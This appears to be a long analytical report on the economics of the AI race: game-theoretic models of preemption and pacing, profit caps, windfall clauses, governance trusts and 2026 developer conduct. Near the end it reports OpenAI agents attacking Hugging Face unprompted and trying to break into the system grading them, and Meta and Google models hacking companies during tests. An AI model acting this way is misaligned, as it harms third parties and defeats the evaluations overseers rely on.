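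The claim that more firms mean more danger depends partly on the assumption of a fixed pool of resources. That assumption is reasonable for researchers and chips, at least in the short run, but less so for money, since a new AI company usually raises its own. The model also treats speed and safety as competing uses of resources, but some safety work makes an AI system more useful to customers.

### How a shared loss can cancel out

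Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, makes a stronger claim, which is that the size of the catastrophe has no effect on when rivals deploy. Two players are ready to deploy AGI. The one that deploys first is the leader and the other is the follower. Let V be the value of AGI if it works, p the probability that it is safe, D the loss to each player from a catastrophe, I the cost of deploying, and S the share of V that goes to the follower. Their expected payoffs are

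Leader: (1 − S)pV − (1 − p)D − I

Follower: SpV − (1 − p)D

The expected loss from a catastrophe, (1 − p)D, appears in both. Subtracting the follower's payoff from the leader's removes it:

Leader − Follower = (1 − 2S)pV − I

A player prefers to lead whenever this is positive, which means that V is above I/[(1 − 2S)p].

For example, suppose V is 50, D is 1,000 and I is 10, all in billions of dollars. AGI has a 90% chance of being safe, in which case the follower gets nothing. The leader's expected payoff is −65 and the follower's is −100, so each player wants to go first. If the catastrophe were ten times as bad, the payoffs would be −965 and −1,000, and going first would still be better by 35.

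A player without a rival would wait until V exceeded about 122. Tan calls the range between the two thresholds, here from 11 to 122, the "suicide region", because players in it deploy even though they expect to lose by doing so. A larger D widens this region by raising only the upper threshold.

In a nuclear standoff, by contrast, a side that waits can expect to survive. Its payoff is about 0 instead of −100, so a more destructive war makes a first strike less attractive. Tan's result holds only if the follower can't avoid the catastrophe by waiting.

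Tan also doubts that a limited disaster would slow the race, since coming first would be just as valuable afterward. In the example, even if a disaster led both players to lower p from 90% to 50%, going first would still be better by 15.

Tan proposes two ways to restore caution. One is a liability, K, that only the leader pays if its AGI proves unsafe. If the follower gets nothing, the advantage of leading becomes pV − (1 − p)K − I. Tan sets K at 2D so that the leader counts both players' losses. In the example, K is then $2 trillion, and the leader would wait until V exceeded about $233 billion. At the current V of $50 billion, any liability above $350 billion would be enough to prevent deployment.

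No one could pay or collect 2D after global ruin. Tan therefore wants developers to set money aside beforehand and forfeit it if they deploy without an independent safety certificate, whether or not anything goes wrong. Because this penalty is certain, it can be much smaller than one the developer might never have to pay. In the example, forfeiting $35 billion would deter a developer as much as a 10% chance of paying $350 billion.

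The other remedy is to share the prize. The leader waits for the same threshold of 233 if the follower's share is

S = (1 − p)D / [I + 2(1 − p)D]

or about 48% here. To prevent deployment at a V of 50, the follower would need about 39%. With an equal split, neither player has any reason to pay the cost of going first.

Both rules count only the two players' losses. That might be reasonable if the players were governments that cared about their whole populations and few others were at risk. If the players are companies, most of the harm falls on people not counted in Tan's 2D.

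### If the danger depends on who deploys, or when

The risk of catastrophe cancels out of the choice between leading and following only if it is the same whichever player deploys. Tan also considers players who think their own AGI would be safer than their rival's. If a player gives its own AGI a 90% chance of being safe and its rival's 85%, its expected payoff is −65 from leading and −150 from following. The advantage of leading rises from 35 to 85. Tan calls the extra 50 a "saviour premium". It grows with D, the loss from a catastrophe, so players who fear catastrophe more have more reason to hurry.

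Tan cites statements by Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk as examples of this reasoning. Each can sincerely believe that his company is the safest, but at most one can be right. The same arithmetic can give a player who thinks its rival is safer a reason to hold back. If the rival's AGI has a 95% chance of being safe, following is worth −50, which is better than −65.

Whether a player should wait also depends on how soon its rival can deploy. In Tan's model, AGI becomes safer as research continues, but Tan calculates the follower's payoff as if the rival deploys at once with the same chance of success. Suppose instead that the rival needs another year, and the extra research will raise the chance of safety from 90% to 94%. Waiting is then worth −60, so a player that could deploy today should wait. If the catastrophe were ten times as bad, a safety gain of only 0.4 percentage points would be enough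 to justify waiting. Tan partly accepts this, noting that a leader who knew its rival was far behind would start weighing the catastrophe again.

### If the rival might hold back

A firm also has more reason to wait if its rival might wait too. Suppose a firm that gets ahead gains 10 and its rival loses 10, and if either firm races, both face an expected loss of c from a catastrophe. The table shows one firm's payoff.

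| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Firm holds back | 0 | −10 − c |
| Firm races | 10 − c | −c |

If the rival races, racing is better by 10 whatever c is, as in Tan's model. If the rival holds back, racing is better only when c is below 10. When c is below 10, the firms are therefore in a prisoner's dilemma, where each races whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither did. When c is above 10, restraint by both is also stable, because neither firm would gain by racing alone.

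According to Tan, a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon has a similar condition: restraint can last if the misalignment risk outweighs the advantage of moving first. In their RAND report, they still suggest that incentives will continue to favor acceleration. Tan replies that their model describes the choice before a race begins, and that once it is under way each side should take its rival's acceleration for granted. This is an assumption about the rival, though it may be realistic.

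If a firm thinks there is a probability q that its rival will hold back regardless of what the firm does, it should hold back too when q is above 10/c. That threshold is 50% when c is 20 and 10% when c is 100. A larger catastrophe therefore gives a firm more reason to hold back, unless its rival is certain to race.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can watch each other and change speed at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed fraction, g, of the firms' top speed. If the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms face a continuing risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits. At top speed, a firm's own progress raises its profits at rate a, and its rival's progress lowers them at rate b.

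In the simplest version, the yearly risk is the same however far AI gets ahead of safety. Starting level with safety, the firms have three possibilities:

- If the risk is below (1 − g)(a − b), they race, and permanent restraint isn't an equilibrium.
- If it is between that level and (1 − g)a, racing and "pacing", which means advancing only as fast as safety does, are both equilibria.
- If it is higher still, pacing is an equilibrium and all-out racing is not.

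Suppose a is 20% a year, b is 15%, and safety advances at half the firms' top speed. The two limits are then 2.5% and 10%. When both firms race, their profits grow 2.5 percentage points a year faster than when both pace, so both prefer to race if the risk is below 2.5%. Between 2.5% and 10%, both would prefer that they both pace, but a firm that slows down alone loses more in growth than it gains in safety.

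In this model, unlike in Tan's, greater danger makes restraint more likely, because the rival can respond and the leader can reduce the danger by slowing down. The model also assumes that safety research advances by itself and that both firms know how far it has progressed. If that research is already too far behind, the leader keeps racing.

Secrecy makes restraint harder. With the same figures and a discount rate of 8% a year, pacing can last even if firms take about 14 months to discover a rival's progress when the yearly risk is 3%, or about six years when it is 5%. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside AI companies could shorten this delay. Their earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (2026), models firms that can't start again once they stop. When the risk is high relative to profits in that model, each firm wants to stop only if its rival does, and poor monitoring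 turns the race into a war of attrition.

Some evidence suggests that people respond to their rivals in this way. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. Unsafe development was faster and earned more immediately, but it built up a risk that could reach 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Participants were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had or when they were behind, and less likely when they were ahead. Their attitude to risk mattered less. These findings were exploratory, and the experiment didn't test a shared catastrophe, because the risk fell only on the person who took it.

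### Do more competitors make the race more dangerous?

The models disagree about this because they make different assumptions about whose carelessness matters.

| Model | Whose choice determines the danger | Effect of more competitors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Armstrong and colleagues | The winner's | Usually more danger |
| Polborn | The least restrained developer's | Less danger once there are two |
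| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | Each firm's, through its spending on safety | More danger if they divide a fixed pool of resources |
| Tan | Whoever deploys first | None on the cancellation |

In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a team's carelessness hurts it only if it wins. With ten teams, each wins a tenth of the time, but cutting corners improves a team's chance of winning by as much as it would with two. In Polborn's model, a developer that goes further than the rest endangers itself whether or not it wins, and going further improves its chance of winning by less as rivals are added.

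Armstrong and colleagues found an exception in which more teams make disaster less likely. It occurs when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a lot. With an enmity of 0.5 and a μ (the importance of capability) of 5, the chance of disaster is 3% for two teams and 1.3% for five. Only weak teams take risks in this case, and the most capable of five teams is rarely weak.

Polborn's result also assumes that newcomers want the prize no more than the existing rivals do. If two more developers join the original two and one of the newcomers values the prize at 0.2 instead of 0.1, then with α at 3 the risk rises from 6.7% to 9.7%, because everyone has to match the most eager developer. *To regulate or not* (2019) has a related result in its model of how safe and unsafe strategies spread among competing teams. A larger group is more likely to include at least one unsafe team,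 which then wins.

Having more developers also creates more chances for an accident if their risks are independent. Two developers that each had a 6.7% chance of causing a catastrophe would together have a 13% chance, and four with a 5.2% chance each would together have a 19% chance. AI developers train their own models and differ in how much they want to win, so Polborn's reassuring result about extra competitors probably doesn't apply to them. But in both his model and the one by Armstrong and colleagues, a developer with no rivals would have no reason to cut corners.

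### Whether racing is in anyone's interest

Some writers deny that racing serves a country's or company's own interests. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that the common view of the race as a prisoner's dilemma underestimates the risks of racing, overestimates its benefits and neglects the alternatives. Racing leaves less time for careful development and for society to adapt, and it makes opponents more likely to race.

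In the table of payoffs above, the first two arguments raise c and lower the value of getting ahead. The argument about opponents changes which outcomes a firm compares, because its choice now affects what its rival does. Suppose c is only 5, which would normally put the firms in a prisoner's dilemma. If racing guarantees that the rival races, a firm that races gets −5. If holding back gives a 70% chance that the rival holds back too, a firm that holds back can expect −4.5. Holding back is then slightly better.

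Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also think that an all-out race would seriously endanger American security. They want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient, drawing on what stabilized the Cold War nuclear rivalry. A country that can come second and still be secure has less reason to deploy early. *Against racing to AGI* favors international cooperation, perhaps with carefully designed deterrence.

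Others doubt that governments would cooperate. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner, who in 2024 called hopes for an international safety treaty "fanciful". *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if they saw falling behind as unacceptable.

These arguments against racing are more convincing for governments than for companies. A government that loses the race still has a country to run, and its citizens would suffer most of the losses from a catastrophe. Racing has so far paid AI companies extremely well. But in September 2026 Amodei called for developers to "pace" the frontier. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind soon supported the idea, according to Fudenberg and Koh. Bueno de Mesquita pointed out to UChicago Harris that someone who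 privately wants to win could still sincerely support a rule that slows everyone down.

### What convex payoffs add to the race

The developers in these models accept a risk of catastrophe because it comes with a better chance of finishing first, so preemption is enough to explain their behavior. They do not need debt, stock options or limited liability to take the risk, and they do not gain from more variable results.

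Developers take more risk when their payoff depends more on being ahead of their rivals. The risk of catastrophe rises sharply in Polborn's model when small advantages matter more, and in Armstrong and colleagues' model when losing is worse.

Limited liability can encourage a firm to race when its rival might hold back. If the rival is sure to deploy at once and with the same risk, protecting shareholders from the catastrophe changes nothing, because they face the same expected loss whether or not their own firm deploys. But suppose the rival might wait, and a survivable disaster would give each firm an expected loss of 20 if its owners had to pay for all the damage, which limited liability reduces to 5. If a lead is worth 10, both firms could hold back at an expected loss of 20, but at 5 each would race even if it knew that the other would not.

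## Profit caps and other attempts to change the payoff

Liability makes a disaster more expensive for a developer's owners. Developers have also tried to change incentives by limiting what owners can gain from an enormous success, or by giving important decisions to people who don't gain from it. Under a profit cap, the holder gains nothing more beyond some point. A promise to give away a fixed percentage reduces all gains by the same proportion, so a larger success still pays the holder more. A trust with voting rights changes who makes decisions without changing what the owners gain.

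### OpenAI's profit cap

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory. By 2019 it wanted billions of dollars for computing power and staff, so it created a company that could sell stakes to investors but limited the returns of both investors and employees. OpenAI (2019) announced that the first investors could receive up to 100 times what they put in. Anything above that would go to the nonprofit, which controlled the company.

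OpenAI negotiated each holder's cap separately and expected lower caps in later rounds. According to *Info on OpenAI’s “profit cap”*, Altman said in 2021 that the cap had fallen to single digits. Fortune (2019) reported that Microsoft, which invested $1 billion in 2019, was not part of the initial round with the 100-fold cap. Microsoft's cap was rumored to be 20 times its investment.

Weiss explains in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups* (2026) that the cap was meant to spread the wealth from artificial general intelligence beyond OpenAI's owners. It was also meant to give investors and employees a reason to weigh safety against profit.

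If an investor put in I, owns a fraction a of a company worth V, and has a cap of k times the investment, the investor and the nonprofit receive

Investor: min(aV, kI)

Nonprofit: max(aV − kI, 0)

The investor's payoff has the same shape as a lender's, and the nonprofit's payoff is that of a call option with the cap as its exercise price. Suppose an investor puts in $10 million. A cautious plan would return 50 times that amount for certain. A bold plan would have a 10% chance of returning 1,000 times that amount and would otherwise return nothing. The table shows average payoffs in millions of dollars.

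| Holder | Cautious plan | Bold plan |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Investor without a cap | 500 | 1,000 |
| Investor with a cap of 100 times | 500 | 100 |
| Nonprofit, if the investor has the cap | 0 | 900 |

The cap makes the gamble unattractive to the investor, but it gives the nonprofit, which controlled OpenAI, a strong financial reason to favor it. OpenAI had some protection against this because the nonprofit's directors could not keep the money, and only directors without a financial stake could vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission. Still, directors who expected to do a lot of good with $900 million might have found the bold plan attractive.

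### How the cap ended

In late 2024 OpenAI proposed to end the nonprofit's control and, reportedly, to lift the caps. Investors had reportedly made a $6.6 billion funding round depend on OpenAI removing the profit cap within two years. After public criticism and talks with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, OpenAI (2025) announced in May that the nonprofit would stay in control but investors would get ordinary stock. Altman told employees that the capped structure had made sense when there might be "one dominant AGI effort", but no longer did with many strong companies. According to Fortune (2025), he also said that more capital would make it easier to buy other companies.

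Altman's first reason is hard to reconcile with a cap of 100 times. If several companies share the market, extreme returns are less likely, so a high cap costs investors little and there is less need to remove it. His reason is easier to reconcile with the lower caps of later investors. Microsoft had reportedly committed more than $13 billion by 2024, and its stake of about 27% after the restructuring was worth about $135 billion, roughly ten times as much. A single-digit cap would have cost an investor with that return a lot of money.

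The restructuring took effect in October 2025. All shareholders now own the same kind of stock, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*, which seems to rule out a cap. Weiss is slightly more cautious about this, because one group of critics complained in November that OpenAI had not disclosed the details of its current caps. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the company, worth about $130 billion according to *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025). It also received a warrant tied to a tenfold rise in the share price. The Foundation therefore exchanged its claim on extreme outcomes for ordinary stock and a smaller option, while investors' returns became proportional to the company's value.

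The attorneys general focused on who controls OpenAI. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists the conditions that OpenAI accepted, and none of them mentions a cap. The Foundation appoints and removes the company's directors. On safety and security, those directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. A safety committee of the Foundation can stop a release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit it. OpenAI's agreement with the California Attorney General (2025) also keeps the nonprofit in control.

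### A capped shareholder and a safety feature

Weiss doubts that a cap makes owners care more about safety. In Weiss's example, a startup worth $100 million has two equal shareholders, one of them with a cap. Its managers want to add a safety feature that would benefit the public. The feature has a 50% chance of raising the company's value to $120 million, perhaps by preventing lawsuits, and a 50% chance of lowering it to $90 million because it costs more than it saves. On average it adds $5 million, so the shareholder without a cap gains $2.5 million and supports it. The table shows the capped shareholder's payoff in millions of dollars.

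| Cap | Without the feature | Feature pays off | Feature doesn't pay off | Average with the feature | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 50 | 50 | 50 | 45 | 47.5 | −2.5 |
| 500 | 50 | 60 | 45 | 52.5 | +2.5 |

With a cap of $5 million, the shareholder gets $5 million whatever happens, so even slight concern for the public would be enough to win their support for the feature. With a cap of $500 million, the shareholder behaves as if there were no cap. A cap of $50 million, close to what the shareholder already expects, is a problem because the shareholder can lose from the feature but can't gain. They will oppose it unless they care enough about the public to give up $2.5 million.

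The result is correct but narrow. With these numbers, the shareholder opposes the feature only if the cap is between $45 million and $55 million. The result also depends on the feature making the company's value less certain, whereas many precautions work more like insurance. Suppose that without a precaution the company has a 90% chance of being worth $110 million and a 10% chance of an accident that leaves it worth nothing. With the precaution, it is worth $100 million for certain. The shareholder without a cap gains $0.5 million on average from the precaution. The one with a $50 million cap gains $5 million, because the cap would have kept them from receiving the extra money from skipping it.

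A profit cap near the expected payout makes people dislike commercial risk in general. That helps when the dangerous course is also the commercially risky one, but it also discourages investment in safety when the return is uncertain.

### Profits that a cap doesn't reach

Weiss also objects that many investors in AI companies make their money elsewhere. Deals that included corporate investors accounted for 89.7% of the money invested in generative AI startups from January to mid-October 2023. Corporate investors often want early access to technology, or customers for their own products. Weiss cites a survey of 79 corporate venture units in which only 11% put financial returns ahead of these strategic aims.

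Microsoft shows how large the other profits can be. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services as part of the 2025 restructuring. If Microsoft kept 20% of that as profit, it would make $50 billion, more than twice what it could have received on its first $1 billion investment under the rumored cap. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* says that Microsoft would also reportedly continue to receive about 20% of OpenAI's revenue until an expert panel confirmed that OpenAI had built AGI.

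Individuals can have outside interests too. Weiss notes that OpenAI reportedly did or discussed business with the fusion company Helion and the forum site Reddit while Altman held stakes in both.

These profits could well lead an investor to push for faster development. But a cap still removes the shares' reward for an extreme outcome, and only some of the other income replaces it. A contract for $250 billion of cloud services pays Microsoft the same whether OpenAI is worth $1 trillion or $10 trillion, so for that income Microsoft mainly needs OpenAI to survive and pay its bills. A share of revenue, however, keeps growing with OpenAI's success. To limit what an investor like Microsoft could gain from a gamble, a cap would have to cover the revenue share as well as the stock.

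### The windfall clause

A cap applies to each investor's return. O’Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020), in *The Windfall Clause*, proposed a limit that applies to the whole company and begins only when its profits are enormous. A company would sign a binding promise to donate part of its annual profits if they reached a certain share of the world's economic output. They suggested these rates as an illustration:

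| Annual profits as a share of world output | Part of the profits in this band that the company donates |
| --- | --- |
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

A company whose profits equaled 2% of world output would donate about a tenth of them. Apple's 2018 profits were about 0.06% of world output, too little to require a donation. Saudi Aramco was the only company with profits large enough to reach the second band, and O'Keefe and colleagues knew of none that had ever reached the third.

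The clause changes the payoff only slightly, since the company keeps at least half of every additional dollar. Suppose world output is $100 trillion, and a developer can either make $1 trillion a year for certain or take a 10% chance of making $10 trillion. Without the clause, the two options are worth the same on average. With it, the developer keeps $991 billion from the certain option and an average of $819 billion from the gamble. It would therefore refuse the gamble at these odds, but accept it if the chance of success were above about 12%.

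The clause might do more to slow a race. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* adds it to the model by Armstrong and colleagues, in which teams give up safety to finish first. Donations narrow the gap between winning and losing, much as Tan's proposal to share the prize does, provided that the losers value the causes that receive the money. Take the earlier case of two teams that know each other's capabilities and face a 67% chance of disaster. If the winner has to donate half the prize, the model gives these results:

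- The chance falls to 42% if the teams value donated money as much as their own.
- It falls to 52% if they value it half as much.
- It stays at 67% if they don't value it at all.

In the last case the clause only makes the prize smaller, and a team in this model has nothing except the prize to lose in a disaster. A smaller prize does reduce the risk if a developer would also lose something else. In Polborn's model, where every developer loses much more than the prize is worth in a catastrophe, halving the prize reduces the risk from 6.7% to 3.5% with two rivals and an α of 3.

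Companies have to be willing to sign a windfall clause, and the best time to ask is when a windfall seems unlikely, because the promise then costs them little. O'Keefe and colleagues warned that a company with a clear prospect of enormous profits would be much harder to persuade. They also acknowledged that the clause shares out the money from advanced AI but leaves the technology under private control.

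### Giving away 80%

Anthropic's founders pledged to give away 80% of their equity. Unlike a profit cap, the pledge reduces a founder's payoff by the same proportion however well the company does, so it doesn't change which gambles raise the founder's average payoff.

The pledge can still matter when the founder weighs money against something else, such as their own life. Suppose the founder with $20 billion of stock would pay $10 million to avoid a one-in-1,000 chance of dying. If that amount rises in proportion to the risk, the founder would accept up to a 2% chance of death for a plan that raised the value of the stock by 1%, or $200 million. After giving away 80%, the founder would keep only $40 million of that gain and would accept at most a 0.4% chance of death. This assumes that the founder gets no satisfaction from the larger donation.

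A founder who does care about the donation may become bolder. Suppose a plan has even odds of turning the $20 billion into $45 billion or nothing. Someone who values personal wealth by its square root would refuse, because the gamble is worth only as much to them as a certain $11.25 billion. But many donors think the second billion dollars they give does nearly as much good as the first. If they judge the gamble by the average amount they could give away, $22.5 billion, it looks better than keeping $20 billion. So the pledge weakens the selfish motive for taking risks, but may also remove some of the caution founders feel when all their wealth is in one company.

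### Anthropic's trust and the founders' votes

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust changes who elects the company's directors but leaves everyone's payoff the same. Weiss describes the trust, which the company set up in 2023. Its five trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic and hold a special class of stock that lets them elect a growing number of directors, eventually a majority. They serve one-year terms and choose their own successors. A trustee gains nothing if Anthropic's value rises from $1 trillion to $10 trillion, so trustees have no financial reason to take risks in pursuit of that gain.

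The trustees' independence is limited. They must balance shareholders' financial interests against the company's mission and the interests of others it affects, whereas OpenAI's directors must ignore shareholders' interests on questions of safety. Under the original design, a large enough majority of shareholders could also change the trust without the trustees' consent.

The trust elects most of Anthropic's board, but the founders' special share lets them keep their majority on almost everything else, even if they give away their stock. Fortune reported in October 2026 that this control ends if the company that holds the share has fewer than three founders in it for 90 days. The arrangement protects Anthropic from pressure by public shareholders, whether they want it to take more risks or fewer. But the founders would still have a financial stake, since each would have about $4 billion in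 stock at late-November prices even after giving away 80%.

Weiss thinks formal votes may matter less than they seem to. A developer depends on the companies that supply its money and computing power, and trustees who want the developer to survive may give in to those suppliers. Amazon and Google have no votes at Anthropic, but Anthropic can't easily do without their chips. OpenAI's Foundation has the same problem with OpenAI's suppliers.

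Disinterested people can also make mistakes. Weiss compares an AI system that controls nuclear missiles with one that recommends music. Anyone can see what could go wrong with the missiles, but only an expert can judge how likely it is, and the founders usually know the technology best. Trustees might block a safe product because they don't trust the founders, or approve a dangerous one because they trust them too much. The music system's technology is easy to understand, but its effects on culture are not, so outsiders who know public policy may judge it better than the founders.

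### Paying risk evaluators in cash

The people who test new models for danger have a more direct conflict of interest. *Pay Risk Evaluators in Cash, Not Equity* points out that nearly all staff at AI companies, including those who decide whether a model is safe to release, receive much of their pay in equity. If these evaluators recommend against a release, their own shares are likely to lose value. The paper proposes paying them in cash instead.

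Suppose an evaluator has $5 million in shares and wants to recommend three more months of testing, which would lower the share price by 4%. The delay would cost the evaluator $200,000. If the shares trade at $83, a colleague with options to buy them at $80 would see the price fall below $80 and would make no money by exercising the options. Someone paid only in cash would lose nothing.

Unlike the founders' pledge, paying evaluators in cash entirely removes the link between their pay and the share price, and evaluators are the people whose honesty matters most. If 100 evaluators each received $600,000 a year in cash instead of shares, the company would need another $60 million a year, only about 0.1% of OpenAI's recent annualized revenue.

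The proposal would not remove every conflict of interest. An evaluator who has worked at the company for years may already own a fortune in shares, and would have to sell them too. Evaluators would also still lose their salaries if the company failed or dismissed them after they raised an alarm. And the executives they advise usually own a lot of stock themselves. The proposal therefore works best where someone without a stake, such as OpenAI's safety committee, can act on the advice.

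### What these terms cost

Weiss expects profit caps to drive away investors and staff. Venture funds depend on rare, enormous successes, and a cap limits how much they earn from them. Employees can choose uncapped shares elsewhere or demand higher salaries, which leave less money for research.

The power-law distribution gives a rough idea of the cost. If the tail exponent is 1.2 and the smallest multiple is 1, an investment returns six times its cost on average. A cap of 100 times reduces this to about four, although fewer than one investment in 200 would ever reach the cap. To make up the difference, the company would have to give the investor about 57% more shares for the same money. A cap of 20 times would reduce the average to about 3.3. (The windfall clause is cheaper for investors because it leaves them at least half of each extra dollar.)

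If only one developer accepts such terms, investors can fund its rivals instead. To address this objection to their clause, O'Keefe and colleagues suggested that a company could promise shares to charity instead of cash, and sell new investors preferred stock with a prior claim on the profits. That would make it easier to raise money, but it would also restore some of the reward that the clause was meant to limit.

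OpenAI's experience fits Weiss's argument, though it is only one case. It raised billions of dollars despite its profit caps while it was one of a few laboratories with exceptional researchers. Weiss thinks most startups could not have done this. When OpenAI began to need hundreds of billions, investors had more bargaining power and the caps disappeared.

Control by people without a financial stake has lasted longer than profit caps. OpenAI kept its nonprofit in charge, partly because two attorneys general insisted, and Anthropic's trust did not prevent the largest public offering on record. Investors seem to object less to giving up votes than to giving up profits, though they may just expect the trustees never to block a profitable release. Weiss, writing for the corporate governance institute ECGI, suggested that such structures might be better understood as a way to advertise a commitment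 to safety than to enforce it.

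## How much of developers' tolerance of tail risk convex payoffs explain

OpenAI's profit caps ended in October 2025. Four months later, Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause if its models became too dangerous for its safeguards. People who keep the gains from a gamble and pass on the losses might well make both changes. But convex payoffs explain such conduct only if four things are true:

1. The people who make the important decisions hold convex claims.
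2. The choices that make a developer's commercial results more uncertain also increase the danger to the public.
3. People who hold convex claims act on the incentive.
4. The incentive is strong compared with their other motives.

### What developers did and said in 2026

Anthropic has had voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risk since 2023. The rules required stricter safeguards for more capable models, and the company committed to pause development and release if it couldn't put those safeguards in place in time. The version that took effect on February 24, 2026 has no such commitment. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic added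 that this had not yet happened but seemed likely enough to prepare for.

Anthropic (2026) gave three more reasons in its announcement: its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, the political climate had turned against regulation, and one company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements alone. According to Semafor, an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

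The change was smaller than it sounds. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the policy had, since its second version, included a footnote that let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival was about to cross the same threshold without equivalent ones. Anthropic also kept every safeguard it already had. But it used to promise strict safeguards by default, with an exception if its rivals were lax, and it now promises the strictest ones only if its rivals adopt them or it has a clear lead. Williams and Freund think this makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, though they had doubted that it would ever pause.

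In June, Anthropic said it would support a pause if several well-resourced developers in several countries agreed to stop under the same conditions (Fortune, 2026). In July, more than 1,000 employees of AI companies asked the US government to pace development. On September 8, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, saying it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives" (quoted in McLauchlan, 2026, *Are AI labs “gambling with our lives”?*). Evan Hubinger, who leads an Anthropic team that stress-tests the company's safety methods, put the chance that AI kills everyone in the next decade at more than 10%. He said the company was doing its best but didn't yet have a plan to solve the problem.

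Four days after Coxon's resignation, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for developers to slow down. One reason he gave was that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was helping to build its successors. The other was that a group of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without anyone asking them to, and had tried to break into the system that graded them. Amodei promised to give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, and asked other companies and governments to agree on limits. The leaders of other large AI companies had joined his call by the following Monday, according to *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026).

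At the end of the month, six AI companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump that covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

Amodei published a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), in November, the month of Anthropic's listing. He proposed laws that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and set speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. He still called a pause infeasible and undesirable.

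On November 18, the day before the listing, a statement organized by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety described Anthropic as "not a safe AI company". Its signers accused the company of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organizers also cited the February policy change. The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) reported that the signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster. The organizers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week. Investors don't seem to have minded, since Anthropic's shares rose 17% on their first day.

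### What the people who decide own

The seven founders control most votes at Anthropic, and the value of their shares now rises and falls almost in proportion to the company's value. Investors' liquidation preferences were still in force when the policy changed in February, but they were probably too small to make much difference to the founders.

People without shares also took part. Under Anthropic's rules, the board approves changes to the policy in consultation with the company's trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company. If the trustees objected, they didn't prevent the change. They might have given in to shareholders or found the argument about competitors convincing.

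OpenAI's Sam Altman is a harder case for the theory. He told the US Senate in May 2023 that he had no equity in OpenAI, and he reportedly received none in the 2025 restructuring. Any shares he received later couldn't explain his earlier decisions. Yet OpenAI under him has raced at least as hard as Anthropic, whose founders each own about $20 billion of stock. He may want rewards other than stock options, such as influence or success for the companies he has invested in.

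Employees who own shares can put pressure on a leader who owns none. When OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Altman in November 2023, nearly all of the staff threatened to leave, and he returned within days. Many of them had been about to sell shares at a high price. Nobody can say how much the planned sale mattered compared with loyalty to Altman, but it's a reason to consider the financial incentives of people without formal votes, too.

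An older episode at OpenAI is better evidence that the wish to win doesn't depend on shares. Page Hedley, a policy adviser hired in 2017, suggested that a coalition of laboratories could avert a dangerous arms race. Hedley recalled in the New Yorker that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept asking how to raise more money and how to win (quoted in Alexander 2026, *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*). OpenAI was still a nonprofit with no shares to sell, so Brockman had no convex claim, though he may have hoped to own shares one day.

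Alphabet and Meta are old, profitable companies whose value comes mostly from advertising. Meta's founder, Mark Zuckerberg, controls most of its votes, and his shares rise and fall in proportion to the company's value. If developers were reckless because of preferred stock, stock options and venture funds, Alphabet and Meta should be noticeably more careful than OpenAI and Anthropic.

Google and Meta don't seem to be more cautious than Anthropic. Google released two leading models within three weeks in the autumn. Models from both companies also broke into real companies' systems during tests, much as Anthropic's did, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (2026). Semafor reported that the head of Google DeepMind, like Amodei, has suggested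 that no company can slow down alone without help from regulators.

There are two good replies to this comparison. First, Alphabet and Meta may also be chasing a winner-take-all prize, which can make even ordinary shareholders want to gamble, so the comparison is evidence about financial terms and not about the prize. Second, a few companies with convex claims could force everyone else to hurry. If Google races only because OpenAI threatens its search business, OpenAI's investors could be responsible for some of Google's haste too. This is hard to rule out because every race so far has included startups.

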